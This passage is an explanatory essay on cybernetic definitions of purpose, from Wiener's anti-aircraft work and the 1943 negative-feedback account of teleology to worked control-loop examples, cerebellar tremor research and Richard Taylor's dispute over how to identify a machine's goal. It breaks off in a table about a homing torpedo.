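# Cybernetic definitions of purpose: negative feedback, directive correlation, the homeostat and perceptual control

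## Purpose, mechanism and the feedback loop

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Peter Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, dates the word to the summer of 1947, when the American mathematician Norbert Wiener took it from the Greek for "steersman". From 1943 to the 1970s, several people in and around the field tried to say in mechanical terms what makes a system purposeful. A cat chasing a mouse seems to differ in kind from a stone rolling downhill, though both end up somewhere. The cyberneticians looked for the difference in how a system's parts act on one another, or in the pattern of its behaviour, without appealing to minds or souls.

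Wiener, the engineer Julian Bigelow and the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth published the founding paper in 1943. In Britain, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had already outlined a mechanical theory of adaptation in 1940, and he built a machine to demonstrate it in 1947. Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* followed in 1950. Asaro counts Ashby and Sommerhoff among those who discovered the same ideas independently. The American William T. Powers applied the engineers' theory of control to psychology, in two joint papers in 1960 and in his own work in 1973.

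### Final causes and the behaviourists

They inherited an old difficulty. Aristotle distinguished four kinds of cause. For a house, these are the bricks (material), the plan (formal), the builder's work (efficient) and the shelter the house will give (final). Modern science kept only the efficient cause. In *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, Ernst von Glasersfeld judges that it dropped the others somewhat cavalierly. Scientists objected most to the final cause, because teleology, or explanation by ends, seems to run backwards in time. If a bird gathers twigs in March because of the eggs it will lay in April, a later event explains an earlier one. And if a storm destroys the nest before the bird lays, the explanation rests on an event that never happens.

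Crediting the bird with an idea of the eggs, or a wish for them, puts the goal in the present and removes the problem about time, but many experimental psychologists of the period found this solution just as objectionable. Behaviourists such as John B. Watson and B. F. Skinner wanted to eliminate mental states from science as a form of metaphysics, as the historian Peter Galison explains in an interview, Najafi and Galison (2003), *The Ontology of the Enemy*. They preferred to explain behaviour by stimulus and response, in which an event comes first and the movement follows. Henry Yin, in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, finds that this kind of one-way causation still dominates the study of behaviour. It rests, he says, on the assumption that causes precede effects, so a goal, being a future state, cannot cause anything now.

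Powers later listed William McDougall (1931) and Edward Tolman (1932) among the psychologists who had tried to deal with inner purposes. He judged that all such arguments, including his own, were qualitative and had failed to settle the matter.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* that teleology had fallen into disrepute chiefly because its definition implied a cause later than its effect, and that scientists who rejected this idea also dismissed the importance of purpose. Von Glasersfeld comes to much the same conclusion. He splits the final cause into two components, one of which breaks no rule of science, and blames a narrow school of psychology for confusing goal-directed behaviour with metaphysics. Both accounts come from supporters of the cybernetic answer, and they perhaps make the behaviourists look more careless than they were. Avoiding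 the word "purpose" was reasonable as long as nobody could point to a mechanism that did what purposes seem to do.

### The anti-aircraft predictor

Wiener encountered such a mechanism through wartime gunnery. In September 1940, while German bombers were attacking Britain, he offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research. He took up the problem of where to aim anti-aircraft guns. Wiener (1948) explains in *Cybernetics* that aircraft had become so fast that a gunner had to fire at the place where plane and shell would meet, which the shell might take up to 20 seconds to reach. The obvious method, extending the plane's course in a straight line, works only until the first shell bursts and the pilot begins to zigzag.

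The pilot's freedom has limits, though. Too sharp a turn will make him black out or break up the plane, the control surfaces need time to take effect, and a man under fire tends to fall back on his training. His recent path therefore helps predict his next few seconds. Wiener and Bigelow designed a device, the anti-aircraft predictor, that calculated a future position from a statistical description of the last several tens of seconds of flight. Najafi and Galison report that data from one pilot were a poor guide to another, and that the device never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead. Officials who watched it found even that uncanny. It failed as a weapon, and Andrew Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project was not a success.

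The idea that survived from the anti-aircraft work was about the people involved. A man usually pointed the gun and another flew the target, so the designers needed a mathematical description of both men. Wiener and Bigelow concluded that an extremely important factor in voluntary action is what control engineers call feedback, in which the difference between the intended and actual motion becomes a new input that drives the correction. Wiener's example is a ship's steering engine. A gap between the positions of the wheel and the tiller opens a steam valve, the steam moves the tiller, and the tiller's movement closes the valve. If friction holds the tiller back, the valve opens further and the steam pushes harder, so the tiller ends up close to where the helmsman set the wheel, almost regardless of the load.

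Wiener thought that a person picks up a pencil in a similar way. Hardly anyone knows which muscles the act requires. The nervous system continually receives information, from the eyes or from the joints and muscles, about how far the hand still is from picking up the pencil, and the movement reduces that distance in stages. Patients who no longer receive this information from their limbs, as in one form of late syphilis, cannot pick up the pencil unless they watch their hands.

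The analogy also let Wiener and Bigelow guess at a human disorder from a fault in machines. A steering engine that corrects too abruptly overshoots, then overshoots again when it corrects the error, an oscillation that engineers call hunting. Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any patients did the same when they reached for something. He answered at once that they did, and that physicians called the condition purpose tremor and often found it with injuries to the cerebellum. (Asaro puts Rosenblueth on the gun project, but in Wiener's own account the two men approached him with the question.) Wiener took the answer as a most significant confirmation. It is one clinical resemblance, without measurements, but he and Bigelow had predicted it before they asked. Galison (1994), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, describes how Wiener kept extending the claim, from the enemy pilot to the Allied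 gunner and then to human feedback systems in general.

Feedback devices existed long before cybernetics. Gary Cziko's *The Engineering of Purpose* begins with a water clock that Ktesibios of Alexandria designed in the third century BC, which had a float valve much like the one in a modern toilet tank, and then describes James Watt's governor of 1788, which kept a steam engine at constant speed. In 1927 Harold Black of Bell Laboratories built telephone amplifiers with far more amplification than he needed and used negative feedback to remove most of it, so that the remaining amplification hardly changed as the vacuum tubes aged. According to Pickering, cybernetics began by generalising this familiar engineering idea as far as possible, across machines, animals and people.

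### The control loop

The loop itself needs only two equations. Its quantities, with a heated room as the example, are these:

- The input *p* is the present value of whatever the loop senses, here the temperature of the room.
- The reference value *r*, or set point, is the value at which the loop holds its input, here the setting on the dial.
- The error is the difference *r* − *p*.
- The output *o* is what the loop does to the sensed quantity, here the number of degrees by which the heater warms the room.
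- The gain *K* is the amount of output per unit of error.
- The disturbance *d* is the outside influence. It takes its value from what would happen if the loop did nothing, so here it is the temperature of the room without heating.

The first equation describes the controller, which produces output in proportion to the error:

*o* = *K*(*r* − *p*)

The second describes the room, whose temperature is the unheated temperature plus the heater's contribution:

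*p* = *o* + *d*

Each equation contains what the other determines. The error sets the output, and the output changes the error. Putting the first into the second gives *p* = *Kr* − *Kp* + *d*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 + *K*) = *Kr* + *d*, and therefore

*p* = (*Kr* + *d*)/(1 + *K*)

Suppose the dial is set to 20 °C and the unheated room would be at −10 °C. With a gain of 9, the room settles at (180 − 10)/10 = 17 °C. With a gain of 99, it settles at (1980 − 10)/100 = 19.7 °C. The table adds a colder night, when the unheated room would fall to −20 °C.

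| Gain *K* | Heater's contribution when *d* = −10 °C | Room when *d* = −10 °C | Room when *d* = −20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no heating) | 0 °C | −10 °C | −20 °C |
| 9 | 27 °C | 17 °C | 16 °C |
| 99 | 29.7 °C | 19.7 °C | 19.6 °C |

Ten degrees of extra cold lowered the room temperature by one degree at the lower gain and by a tenth of a degree at the higher. The loop divides the effect of a disturbance by 1 + *K*.

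The equations give only the resting point. To see why the room comes to rest there, take the gain of 9 and try other temperatures. At 10 °C the error is 10 and the heater runs hard enough to add 90 degrees in the long run, which would bring the room to 80 °C if nothing changed. So the room warms, and as it warms the error shrinks and the heater eases off. At 19 °C the error is only 1, the heater can support only 9 degrees above −10 °C, and the room cools. At 17 °C the heater supplies exactly the 27 degrees that the room loses. (A real heater would reach its maximum power well before the larger of these figures.)

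The room never reaches 20 °C, because this heater's output depends only on the error and would fall to zero at that temperature. Engineers can remove the remaining gap by letting the controller add up the error over time. The loop above is a proportional controller, which makes the algebra easy. Most household thermostats instead switch the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, so the temperature moves up and down within a narrow band. In both devices, the sensed temperature controls the heating.

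In his lecture slides *Feedback control systems*, Stephen Boyd works through a similar case with an electrically heated plate that should reach 150 °F. His first controller has no sensor and supplies the power that would be right if the surroundings were at 70 °F. When they are actually at 65 °F, the plate ends up 5 degrees too cold. Adding a correction proportional to the measured error, with a gain of 10, cuts the shortfall to 0.45 degrees. If instead the power warms the plate 10 per cent less than the designer assumed, the same correction cuts an error of 8 degrees to about 1. Feedback thus also compensates for wrong assumptions about the system's own parts, which is what Black wanted for his amplifiers. But it cannot correct for a bad sensor. The textbook *Basic and Advanced Regulatory Control* gives the example of a household that gets cold because someone has put a lamp next to the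 thermostat. The loop keeps the thermostat's reading near the set point, but the lamp makes that reading higher than the temperature of the room.

### Why the loop needs no future event

At any moment the heater's output depends on the present temperature reading and dial setting. The output then changes the temperature a little, which produces a new reading. A diagram of these steps forms a circle, but each step follows the previous one in time. Cziko describes this as present causes having present effects, with causation running in a circle.

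The reference value of 20 °C in the explanation is a present fact about the device, such as the position of a dial or the tension of a spring. In the worked example the room never reaches 20 °C, so that future state could not have raised the temperature from −10 °C, just as eggs that are never laid could not have caused a bird to gather twigs. Hunting is also evidence that the cause is not a future state. A steering engine with a delay overshoots because it is still responding to an error that has already gone. If a future state drew the rudder towards itself, there would be no reason to expect the rudder to overshoot.

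A feedback loop needs very little energy on its return path. A thermometer, for example, takes almost no heat from the room. Warren McCulloch, who summed up the postwar Macy conferences where the cyberneticians met, recalled their discovery that negative feedback depends on information about the outcome so far, not on the energy returned.

Such a loop answers the behaviourist objection that goals would require the future to act on the present. It moves toward a set value through ordinary causation, and it does so without mental states. On Galison's reading, Wiener saw himself as extending behaviourism to cover intention. Whether the loop deserves the word "purpose" is a separate question, and the thermostat is the obvious case to argue over.

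### Feedback and feedforward

Feedback can act only after an error appears, whereas feedforward acts on the disturbance before it causes one. (Boyd uses "feedforward" more loosely, for any controller that ignores the sensor.) *Basic and Advanced Regulatory Control* describes a hypothetical house whose owner removes the indoor thermostat and lets an outdoor thermometer set the fuel valve, following a schedule based on the insulation. In the example above, a feedforward controller given the unheated temperature of −10 °C supplies exactly 30 degrees of heating and holds the room at 20 °C with no error, a better result than the feedback loop achieves at either gain.

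Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn use the example of someone turning on an oven in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Buffering, feedback, feedforward* (2001) to show what an outdoor sensor misses. If the oven adds 5 degrees, the room with feedforward control goes to 25 °C and stays there. The room with feedback control and a gain of 9 goes from 17 °C to 17.5 °C, even though its controller doesn't detect the oven itself. If a controller uses both methods, supplying the 30 degrees and then correcting in proportion to the error at the same gain, the room ends at 20.5 °C. Heylighen and Joslyn add that the mistakes of pure feedforward accumulate and eventually destroy the system. That seems too strong for the room, where the mistake only persists, but it fits a ship that steers by compass and clock without ever checking its position.

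They also concede that feedback can come too late. It works well because most deviations grow slowly enough for the controller to catch them early, but a person who sees a gun pointing at him should move before he feels the bullet. The anti-aircraft gunner had a similar problem, since he had to aim using a forecast and nothing could correct the shell's path once it had left the barrel. The predictor that set Wiener thinking about feedback was therefore itself closer to feedforward. Rosenblueth and colleagues chose a target-seeking torpedo as their example of a machine with a purpose of its own, rather than the gun, whose workings include no goal.

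## Negative feedback as a definition of purpose

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purpose by classifying behaviour. They split everything an observer can see an object do into two classes, kept one and split it again. The third split produced a class that includes both the target-seeking torpedo and a person lifting a glass of water, and they gave it the old name "teleological". A fourth split separates behaviour that involves prediction from behaviour that does not.

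### Behaviour from the outside

The method treats the object as a closed box. An observer records its input, which is any outside event that modifies the object, and its output, which is any change the object produces in its surroundings. Behaviour is any change of the object relative to its surroundings that can be detected from outside. Rosenblueth and colleagues contrasted this with functional study, which examines an object's structure and internal organisation. By leaving structure out, they could describe machines and animals in the same terms. They wrote that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat, and they recognised that organisms and machines differ greatly inside, since organisms consist mainly of colloids and machines mainly of metal.

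Behaviour in this sense covers almost everything, so they divided it, first by the source of its energy. In active behaviour the object supplies the energy of its output, perhaps from a store that it filled earlier. In passive behaviour the energy either comes straight from the input, as when someone throws a stone, or stays outside the object, which only controls it, as in their example of a soaring bird. A stone rolling downhill is also passive, because it contributes no energy of its own.

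The energy test excludes too much. A bird soaring on rising air can still be heading for its nest, and a sailing ship on course for harbour takes its energy from the wind. If a target-seeking torpedo had its motor replaced with fins and were dropped from an aeroplane, it would still correct its course towards the ship while gravity did the work. All three count as passive, so they are excluded before purpose is considered. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that each of their splits arbitrarily picks out one interesting feature and leaves a shapeless remainder. The rest of their argument doesn't depend on where the energy comes from.

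### Goals, and machines that have them

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless, or random, behaviour. An act is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which is "a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation" with another object or event, in time or in space. When a torpedo hits a ship, for example, the two are in the same place at the same moment. The definition requires only a final condition and something outside the behaving object for it to match, and does not refer to wishes or ideas.

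Rosenblueth and colleagues called the view that all machines are purposeful untenable and gave three counterexamples. The makers of a roulette wheel design it to behave without purpose. A clock has a designer with a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its hands do not move towards any final condition. A gun comes closer to being purposeful, since its bullet can end up in a target, but it works just as well when someone fires it at random, so the goal belongs to the person who aims it. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because its own mechanism responds to the target, so that it turns when the ship turns. According to Rosenblueth and colleagues, engineers had coined the word "servomechanism" for machines with this kind of intrinsic purpose.

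The clock is a harder case than they allowed. A good clock stays in step with the sun for weeks, which looks very much like a definite correlation in time with another object. A ship's steering engine, which they would surely have accepted as a servomechanism, has no final condition in the sense of a last one, since it keeps the tiller matched to the wheel for the whole voyage. Unlike the clock, the steering engine corrects errors. If a wave pushes the tiller aside, the engine brings it back, whereas a clock stays an hour fast if someone moves its hands forward an hour. But the classification introduces correction only at the next split.

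### Feedback and prediction

Engineers used "feedback" in two senses. In the broad sense, some of a machine's output energy returns as input, as in certain amplifiers, where it adds to the original signal. Rosenblueth and colleagues called this positive feedback and set it aside. In the narrow sense, called negative feedback, the remaining error controls the output, as in the steering engine. Rosenblueth and colleagues divided purposeful behaviour into two classes according to whether it uses negative feedback.

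Behaviour is classed as non-feedback if no signals from the goal modify it while it is under way. A snake may strike at a frog, or a frog at a fly, so fast that nerve impulses have no time to travel from the retina to the brain and on to the muscles before the movement is over. Another example is a machine that cannot sense light but has been set to run into a lamp.

An object in the feedback class may follow its target or anticipate it. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to. A cat chasing a mouse heads for a point in front of the mouse, which Rosenblueth and colleagues called first-order prediction because the cat extrapolates only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, since the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow takes prediction of a still higher order.

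| Split | Kept for the next split | Left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | A running cat, a torpedo under power | A thrown stone, a soaring bird |
| Purposeful or random | A target-seeking torpedo | A roulette wheel, a clock, a gun |
| Feedback or non-feedback | A machine that steers by a light | A snake's strike |
| Predictive or non-predictive | A cat heading off a mouse | An amoeba, a bloodhound on a trail |

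A bloodhound following a scent counts as non-predictive because prediction requires information about time as well as space, and they thought a scent gives only spatial information. They also guessed, without offering experimental support, that the nervous system of a rat or a dog cannot make predictions of the third or fourth order, and that this limit may account for part of the gap between humans and other mammals. They hoped the orders of prediction would lead to a graded series of behavioural tests, the same for organisms and machines.

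### Teleology without final causes

Rosenblueth and colleagues used "teleology" to mean purpose controlled by feedback. The controlling error is the difference between the object's state at any time and the final state that an observer interprets as the purpose. Older writers had set teleology against determinism, as if a process that aims at an end could not also follow from earlier conditions. Under the new definition, the opposite of a teleological system is a non-teleological one, so this conflict disappears. The movements of the torpedo's rudder and the bounces of a roulette ball may all follow strictly from earlier conditions, but only the torpedo is teleological.

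Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow said that a proper discussion of causality and final causes was beyond the scope of their essay. Purposefulness in their sense was "quite independent of causality, initial or final". They understood causality as a one-way relationship between one thing and another, whereas teleology was about behaviour, and the two ideas had only a time axis in common.

This separation is too neat. If the error controls the torpedo's course, then a different error would have led to a different course, and that is a claim about causes. Driftwood from a certain river might always reach the same definite final condition by ending up on the same beach, but nobody would call it teleological without some reason to think that its distance from the beach affects how it moves. Rosenblueth and colleagues had eliminated only causes that come later than their effects, and their definition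 still relied on ordinary causes.

### The striking snake and the voluntary act

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wrote that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", but a few lines later they described a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful behaviour without it. They justified the general claim by saying that an object cannot attain a goal unless signals from the goal direct it at some time. The snake does receive such signals, because it sees the frog before it strikes, but it receives none during the strike. The two statements are therefore compatible if "at some time" includes the moment of aiming. The general claim then means only that purposeful behaviour needs information about its goal, which is much weaker than a need for negative feedback as they had defined it.

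Over a longer stretch of behaviour, the snake's striking looks slightly more like negative feedback. If it misses, turns its head and strikes again, it reduces its error from one strike to the next, although it does not correct any strike along the way. The same cannot be said of the machine that someone has set to hit a lamp. It receives no signal from the lamp before, during or after its run, because the signals went to the person who aimed it. In this it is like the gun, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had refused to call purposeful. They created the reverse problem with the stone thrower, since they counted throwing as a kind of feedback behaviour even though nothing can correct the stone once it has left the hand.

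There are two ways to make the scheme consistent. One is to require feedback for all purposeful behaviour, in which case the snake's strike, taken by itself, has no purpose. The other is to let "purposeful" be the wider term and require feedback only for "teleological" behaviour. Rosenblueth and colleagues lean towards the second in their closing pages, where they recommend their narrow sense of "teleological" for its precision. But "purposeful" then depends only on whether an observer may interpret the behaviour as aimed at a goal, a criterion they admitted is vague.

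Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow justified the word "purpose" by appealing to what happens inside the object. The purpose of a voluntary act, they argued, is "not a matter of arbitrary interpretation but a physiological fact". Someone who decides to drink selects a purpose, and the muscle contractions follow automatically. They even blamed the slow progress of physiology on a failure to notice this. An experimenter who stimulates the motor cortex, they said, triggers the output pathways but not a purpose. They may be right, but an observer who records only inputs and outputs cannot watch a person select a purpose. The word "intrinsic" raises the same difficulty. The obvious way to find out whether a goal belongs to the torpedo or to the sailor who launched it is to open the casing and look for a sensor connected to the rudder. Even their argument about the snake depends on how fast nerves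 conduct, which is the kind of functional study they had contrasted with their own.

An experimenter could often tell whether an object is using feedback without opening it. If she moves the frog after the strike has begun and the snake's head continues on its old path, the strike runs without feedback. If she moves the ship and the torpedo follows, the torpedo has a connection to its target. These tests use only inputs and outputs, but they compare what the object does with what it would have done in other circumstances. The 1943 definition of a goal mentions only a final condition and makes no such comparison. The philosopher Richard Taylor soon attacked it as far too broad.

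### Overshoot

Rosenblueth and colleagues also argued that if voluntary movement depends on negative feedback, it should break down in the way that feedback does. They imagined a machine that steers towards a moving light and starts hunting, as an abrupt steering engine does. Each correction swings it further past the light, and it misses.

They gave no formula, but a short calculation shows when this happens. Let *e*(*t*) be the distance from a hand to a glass after *t* corrections, and let each correction move the hand by *k* times the distance that remains. Then

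*e*(*t* + 1) = *e*(*t*) − *k* *e*(*t*) = (1 − *k*) *e*(*t*)

The hand starts 8 cm away, and a minus sign means that it has gone past the glass.

| *k* | Distance after each correction (cm) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | Approaches from one side |
| 1 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | Arrives in one movement |
| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 | Overshoots, then settles |
| 2 | 8, −8, 8, −8 | Swings without end |
| 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 | Swings ever more widely |

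The hand overshoots whenever *k* is greater than 1, and it settles as long as *k* is between 0 and 2. In the last row, every correction still goes in the right direction, but it is too large. When the hand is 12 cm beyond the glass, it moves back 30 cm and ends up 18 cm short.

The loop equations for a heated room seemed to show that more gain always brings the result closer to the target. They describe only the resting point, however, and take for granted that the loop gets there. Where each correction relies on an old reading, too much gain prevents it from ever coming to rest. Wiener worked out the case of a loop with a fixed delay and nothing else wrong with it, and found that the strength of its feedback cannot exceed 1. (The limit is 1 rather than 2 because such a loop computes its whole output afresh each time, whereas the hand adds each correction to the position it has already reached.)

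### The cerebellum hypothesis

Rosenblueth and colleagues considered a patient with damage to the cerebellum, the part at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. At rest he shows no obvious disorder. When he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, as in the bottom row of the table, and the water spills. This seemed to them so much like the behavior of an undamped machine that they tentatively suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback mechanisms of purposeful movement.

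Wiener was more specific in 1948. He thought the cerebellum probably helps proportion the muscles' response to signals from the limb. He also distinguished the voluntary feedback that guides a task from the postural feedbacks that maintain muscle tone, and attributed purpose tremor to voluntary feedback because it appears only when the patient tries to do something. By contrast, the tremor of Parkinson's disease is typically worst at rest and often eases during a task, so some surgeons who have it operate quite efficiently.

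In the calculation above, Wiener's proportioning corresponds to *k*. But a delay can cause the same trouble at a modest *k*. Suppose that the hand, initially at rest 8 cm from the glass, bases each correction on the distance as it was one step earlier:

*e*(*t* + 1) = *e*(*t*) − *k* *e*(*t* − 1)

With *k* = 0.5, which did not overshoot before, the distances are now 8, 4, 0, −2, −2, −1 and 0. With *k* = 1.5, which settled before, they are 8, −4, −16, −10, 14 and 29, and the swings keep growing. A hand's tremor could therefore come from corrections that are too strong or too late.

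Measurements suggest that patients with cerebellar damage act on late feedback. Zimmet, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control*, asked 11 patients and 11 healthy people of similar age to follow an unpredictably moving dot by bending the elbow. They hid the arm and showed a cursor in its place. When they made the cursor move 35 per cent further than the hand, or 35 per cent less far, the patients adjusted their movements about as well as the healthy group, but they lagged more. In the models that fitted best, the patients acted on feedback that was roughly 140 to 180 milliseconds old, while the healthy people behaved as if their feedback had no delay. Zimmet and colleagues took this as support for the still controversial idea that a healthy cerebellum works like a Smith predictor, a controller that simulates the thing it controls so that it can act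 on the simulated position without waiting for the measured one.

A later preprint from the same laboratory gives even more direct evidence against excessive gain. For *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia*, Cao, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) sent virtual-reality headsets to the homes of 17 patients and 18 healthy people and separated their reactions to the target from their corrections of error. The patients had a lower feedback gain than the healthy group, at 1.0 against 1.3. Their feedback delay was longer, at 144 milliseconds against 123, and so was their delay in responding to the target itself, at 245 milliseconds against 185. When Cao and colleagues gave simulated patients the healthy gain, tracking became slightly worse. They suspect that the low gain compensates for the delay by keeping the loop stable, as reducing *k* from 1.5 to 0.5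 does in the calculation.

According to Manto and Mitoma (2025), in *Cerebellar syndromes*, there is now a consensus that cerebellar damage impairs prediction. On this view, the healthy cerebellum contains an internal forward model, which predicts what the body is about to do from its current state and the commands to the muscles. When a healthy person bends the elbow quickly, the biceps starts the movement and the triceps stops it. The triceps becomes active before the movement has stretched it, so it cannot be reacting to the stretch. In patients with cerebellar damage, the triceps acts late and the arm goes too far. The patient then has to rely on delayed feedback, and Manto and Mitoma explain the tremor as a series of late corrections that also overshoot.

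Cabaraux, Gandini and colleagues (2020) favoured the same explanation in *Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions*, but noted that researchers still disagreed about the mechanism by which patients miss their targets. Cerebellar damage also affects more than timing. In *Disentangling acute motor deficits and adaptive responses*, researchers temporarily blocked the cerebellum's output to the motor cortex in monkeys. The animals' muscles produced less force, their movements became more variable, and they failed to compensate for the forces that one moving joint exerts on another.

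The 1943 hypothesis thus looks right that the tremor comes from a poorly working feedback loop that oscillates, as most current accounts still hold, but it looks incomplete about the cerebellum, which seems to contribute mainly predictions to the loop. Rosenblueth and colleagues did include prediction in their scheme, but mostly prediction of where a target will go. In their scheme, only people who throw stones or shoot with slings and bows also have to predict the results of their own actions, whereas a forward model would do that in every reach for a glass.

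Forecasts of this sort also complicate the definition of purpose. Rosenblueth and colleagues defined the controlling error as the difference between the object's actual state and its final state, which an observer could measure. But if a healthy brain steers the hand by an estimate of where the hand is, the controlling error is the distance from that estimate to the glass, which an observer cannot measure directly.

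## The dispute over which goal a machine has

The 1943 definition leaves it to an observer to say what a machine's goal is. Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, objected in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that this gives the observer far too much freedom. He thought the 1943 essay deserved a close look because Wiener had since described it in *Cybernetics*, a book with a growing readership, as the programme for a large body of experiments. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue of *Philosophy of Science*, followed directly by Taylor's rejoinder.

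### Taylor's charges

Some of Taylor's criticisms were about wording. He noted that under the 1943 definition of behaviour, a still object "behaves" if other things move around it, as a lighthouse would whenever a ship went past. Rosenblueth and colleagues had also used the word "correlation" only once, without defining it. Taylor assumed they meant it in the everyday sense of some mutual relationship between two things.

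The 1943 definition of a goal depends on a weak condition. Suppose a torpedo misses its ship, runs out of fuel and sinks onto a rock. It has reached a final condition, at a definite position relative to another object, so the definition allows an observer to call the rock its goal. Taylor returned to this point in his rejoinder, arguing that Rosenblueth and Wiener's description of a goal would oblige them to accept whatever state of affairs actually resulted as the goal.

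Any sensible observer will say that the torpedo's goal was the ship. Taylor suspected that observers say this because they know navies build torpedoes to sink ships. He argued that it is difficult to identify the goal of anything inanimate without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

Negative feedback does not settle which goal a machine has, because Rosenblueth and colleagues measured the error from "a relatively specific goal", which an observer needs to know first. Even when a torpedo corrects its course towards the ship and not towards the rock, the observer must already take the ship as the goal to measure the torpedo's error. Taylor paraphrased negative feedback without the word "goal", saying that the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object and oppose whatever it is doing. He thought this expressed the same idea, but it covers much more. It includes a falling stone,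 which the air pushes back harder as it speeds up, until its speed stops rising, although nobody would describe this as correcting an error.

### The car that follows a man

Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor emphatically objected to almost everything in their paper. They also rebuked him for never explaining what he meant by purpose. In their best-known argument, a car follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver, and they expected the answer to be none. In both cases the car turns when the man turns, and anyone who calls its movements purposeful in one case should do so in the other.

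They also separated a machine's goal from its maker's. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, cites their remark that a weapon could turn out to be organised to kill innocent people, against its designer's intentions. This partly answers the charge about human purposes. If a torpedo that homes on propeller noise turned round and chased the submarine that fired it, an observer could describe what it was doing without relying on anyone's wishes.

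The car example is less helpful because its description already states the purpose. A driver who wanted to return the man's wallet would also follow him and take the same corners, and the two drives would differ only in the last few metres. An observer could ask the man to stop and see whether the car stops too, but until then the car's behaviour fits both purposes. Rosenblueth and Wiener had a good argument that either both human and mechanical drivers have purposes or neither does, but they had not shown that anyone could identify the purpose of either from its behaviour.

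### Desire and belief

In his rejoinder, Taylor admitted that he should have given his own view, but denied that the omission weakened his criticisms. He now proposed that behaviour is purposeful if the agent desires something and believes that the behaviour will help to bring it about. He said that a paper by the philosopher C. J. Ducasse had suggested this analysis. In *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*, Ducasse had found a psychologist's distinction between mechanism and teleology "much too loose". In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry had also started from the agent's mind, provisionally defining purpose in terms of what the agent expects.

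Unlike an outside view of behaviour, Taylor's proposal explains how someone crossing the kitchen for a glass of water knows what he is after without waiting to see where he ends up, as an observer may have to. It also excludes the torpedo. Taylor did not dispute that some objects regulate themselves, and he pointed to a psychologist's 1914 paper that gave many examples, called them "auto-adjustment" and never connected them with purpose.

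But people do many purposeful things without thinking, so Taylor had to stretch the word "belief". He said that if a man's chair collapses under him, we may say the man believed it would hold him, even if he had not thought about it. He stretched "desire" in the same way. Stretching these words makes it harder to deny that a torpedo has a purpose. If sitting down is enough to credit a man with a belief about a chair, it is unclear why turning towards a noise isn't enough to credit a torpedo with a belief about a ship. Taylor could answer that the man has thousands of other beliefs and could tell us about this one if we asked. That is a real difference, but it lies in the rest of the man's mental life, not in the act of sitting down.

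Simple animals are also a problem for Taylor. Bennett, a later philosopher, reversed his order and placed the theory of belief and desire inside a broader theory of goals. On this view, these two concepts apply strongly to humans and apes, less strongly to monkeys, and progressively less to animals that have only weaker analogues of beliefs and desires. The theory of goals must then come first and work without mentioning minds, which is what the cyberneticians wanted.

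C. West Churchman and Russell Ackoff joined the debate in October 1950 with "Purposive Behavior and Cybernetics", in the journal *Social Forces*. Ackoff worked on the subject for decades and came to treat choice as the mark of purpose. *Towards a System of Systems Concepts* (Ackoff, 1971) defines a purposeful system as one that can change its goals while its circumstances stay the same, and that selects ends as well as means. This definition excludes the torpedo without requiring an observer to look for beliefs, but it makes it even harder for the observer to identify a system's goal, because the system can change its goals at any moment.

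The debate did not last. *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1951), a response in the same journal, objected that the exchange had overlooked the psychological side of the problem. This seems unfair to Taylor's rejoinder. By 1972 Ackoff and Fred Emery saw the lack of recent debate as a "scholarly collusion in agreeing not to raise embarrassing questions". Simon (1976) quotes this line in *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*.

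### Searching for something that is not there

The philosopher Israel Scheffler had raised two such questions, in the article "Thoughts on Teleology" at the end of the 1950s and in a 1963 book. One concerns searches for things that do not exist. Explorers looked for a city of gold in South America, and their expeditions were as purposeful as any other. But Rosenblueth and colleagues required signals from the goal "at some time", and a nonexistent city sends no signals. Taylor's account can easily accommodate this case, because people can desire things that do not exist and hold false beliefs about where to find them.

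A homing torpedo with a microphone on each side of its nose turns towards the louder side. If it had heard a ship and then lost it, the words "at some time" in the 1943 account might allow us to say it still has a goal. But if it is launched into an empty sea and has never heard a ship, it has no goal on that account. It will acquire one if a ship comes within range, even though its mechanism has not changed.

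An obvious solution is to look for the goal inside the machine, in its reference value. *The Things We Do* gives the example of a car's cruise control, whose goal becomes the speed the car is going when the driver presses a button. If the driver wanted 65 miles per hour but pressed the button at 58 by mistake, the cruise control holds 58, so the goal in this sense does not depend on what the driver wanted.

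For the torpedo, *L* and *R* are the loudness at the left and right microphones. The input is the difference *R* − *L*, the reference value is 0, and the error is therefore *L* − *R*. A positive error turns the torpedo left. The readings in the table are invented.

| Situation | *L* | *R* | Error | What the torpedo does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship ahead, to the left | 6 | 4 | 2 | Turns left |
| Ship straight ahead | 5 | 5 | 0 | Keeps its course |
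| Ship directly behind | 2 | 2 | 0 | Keeps its course |
| No ship | 0 | 0 | 0 | Keeps its course |

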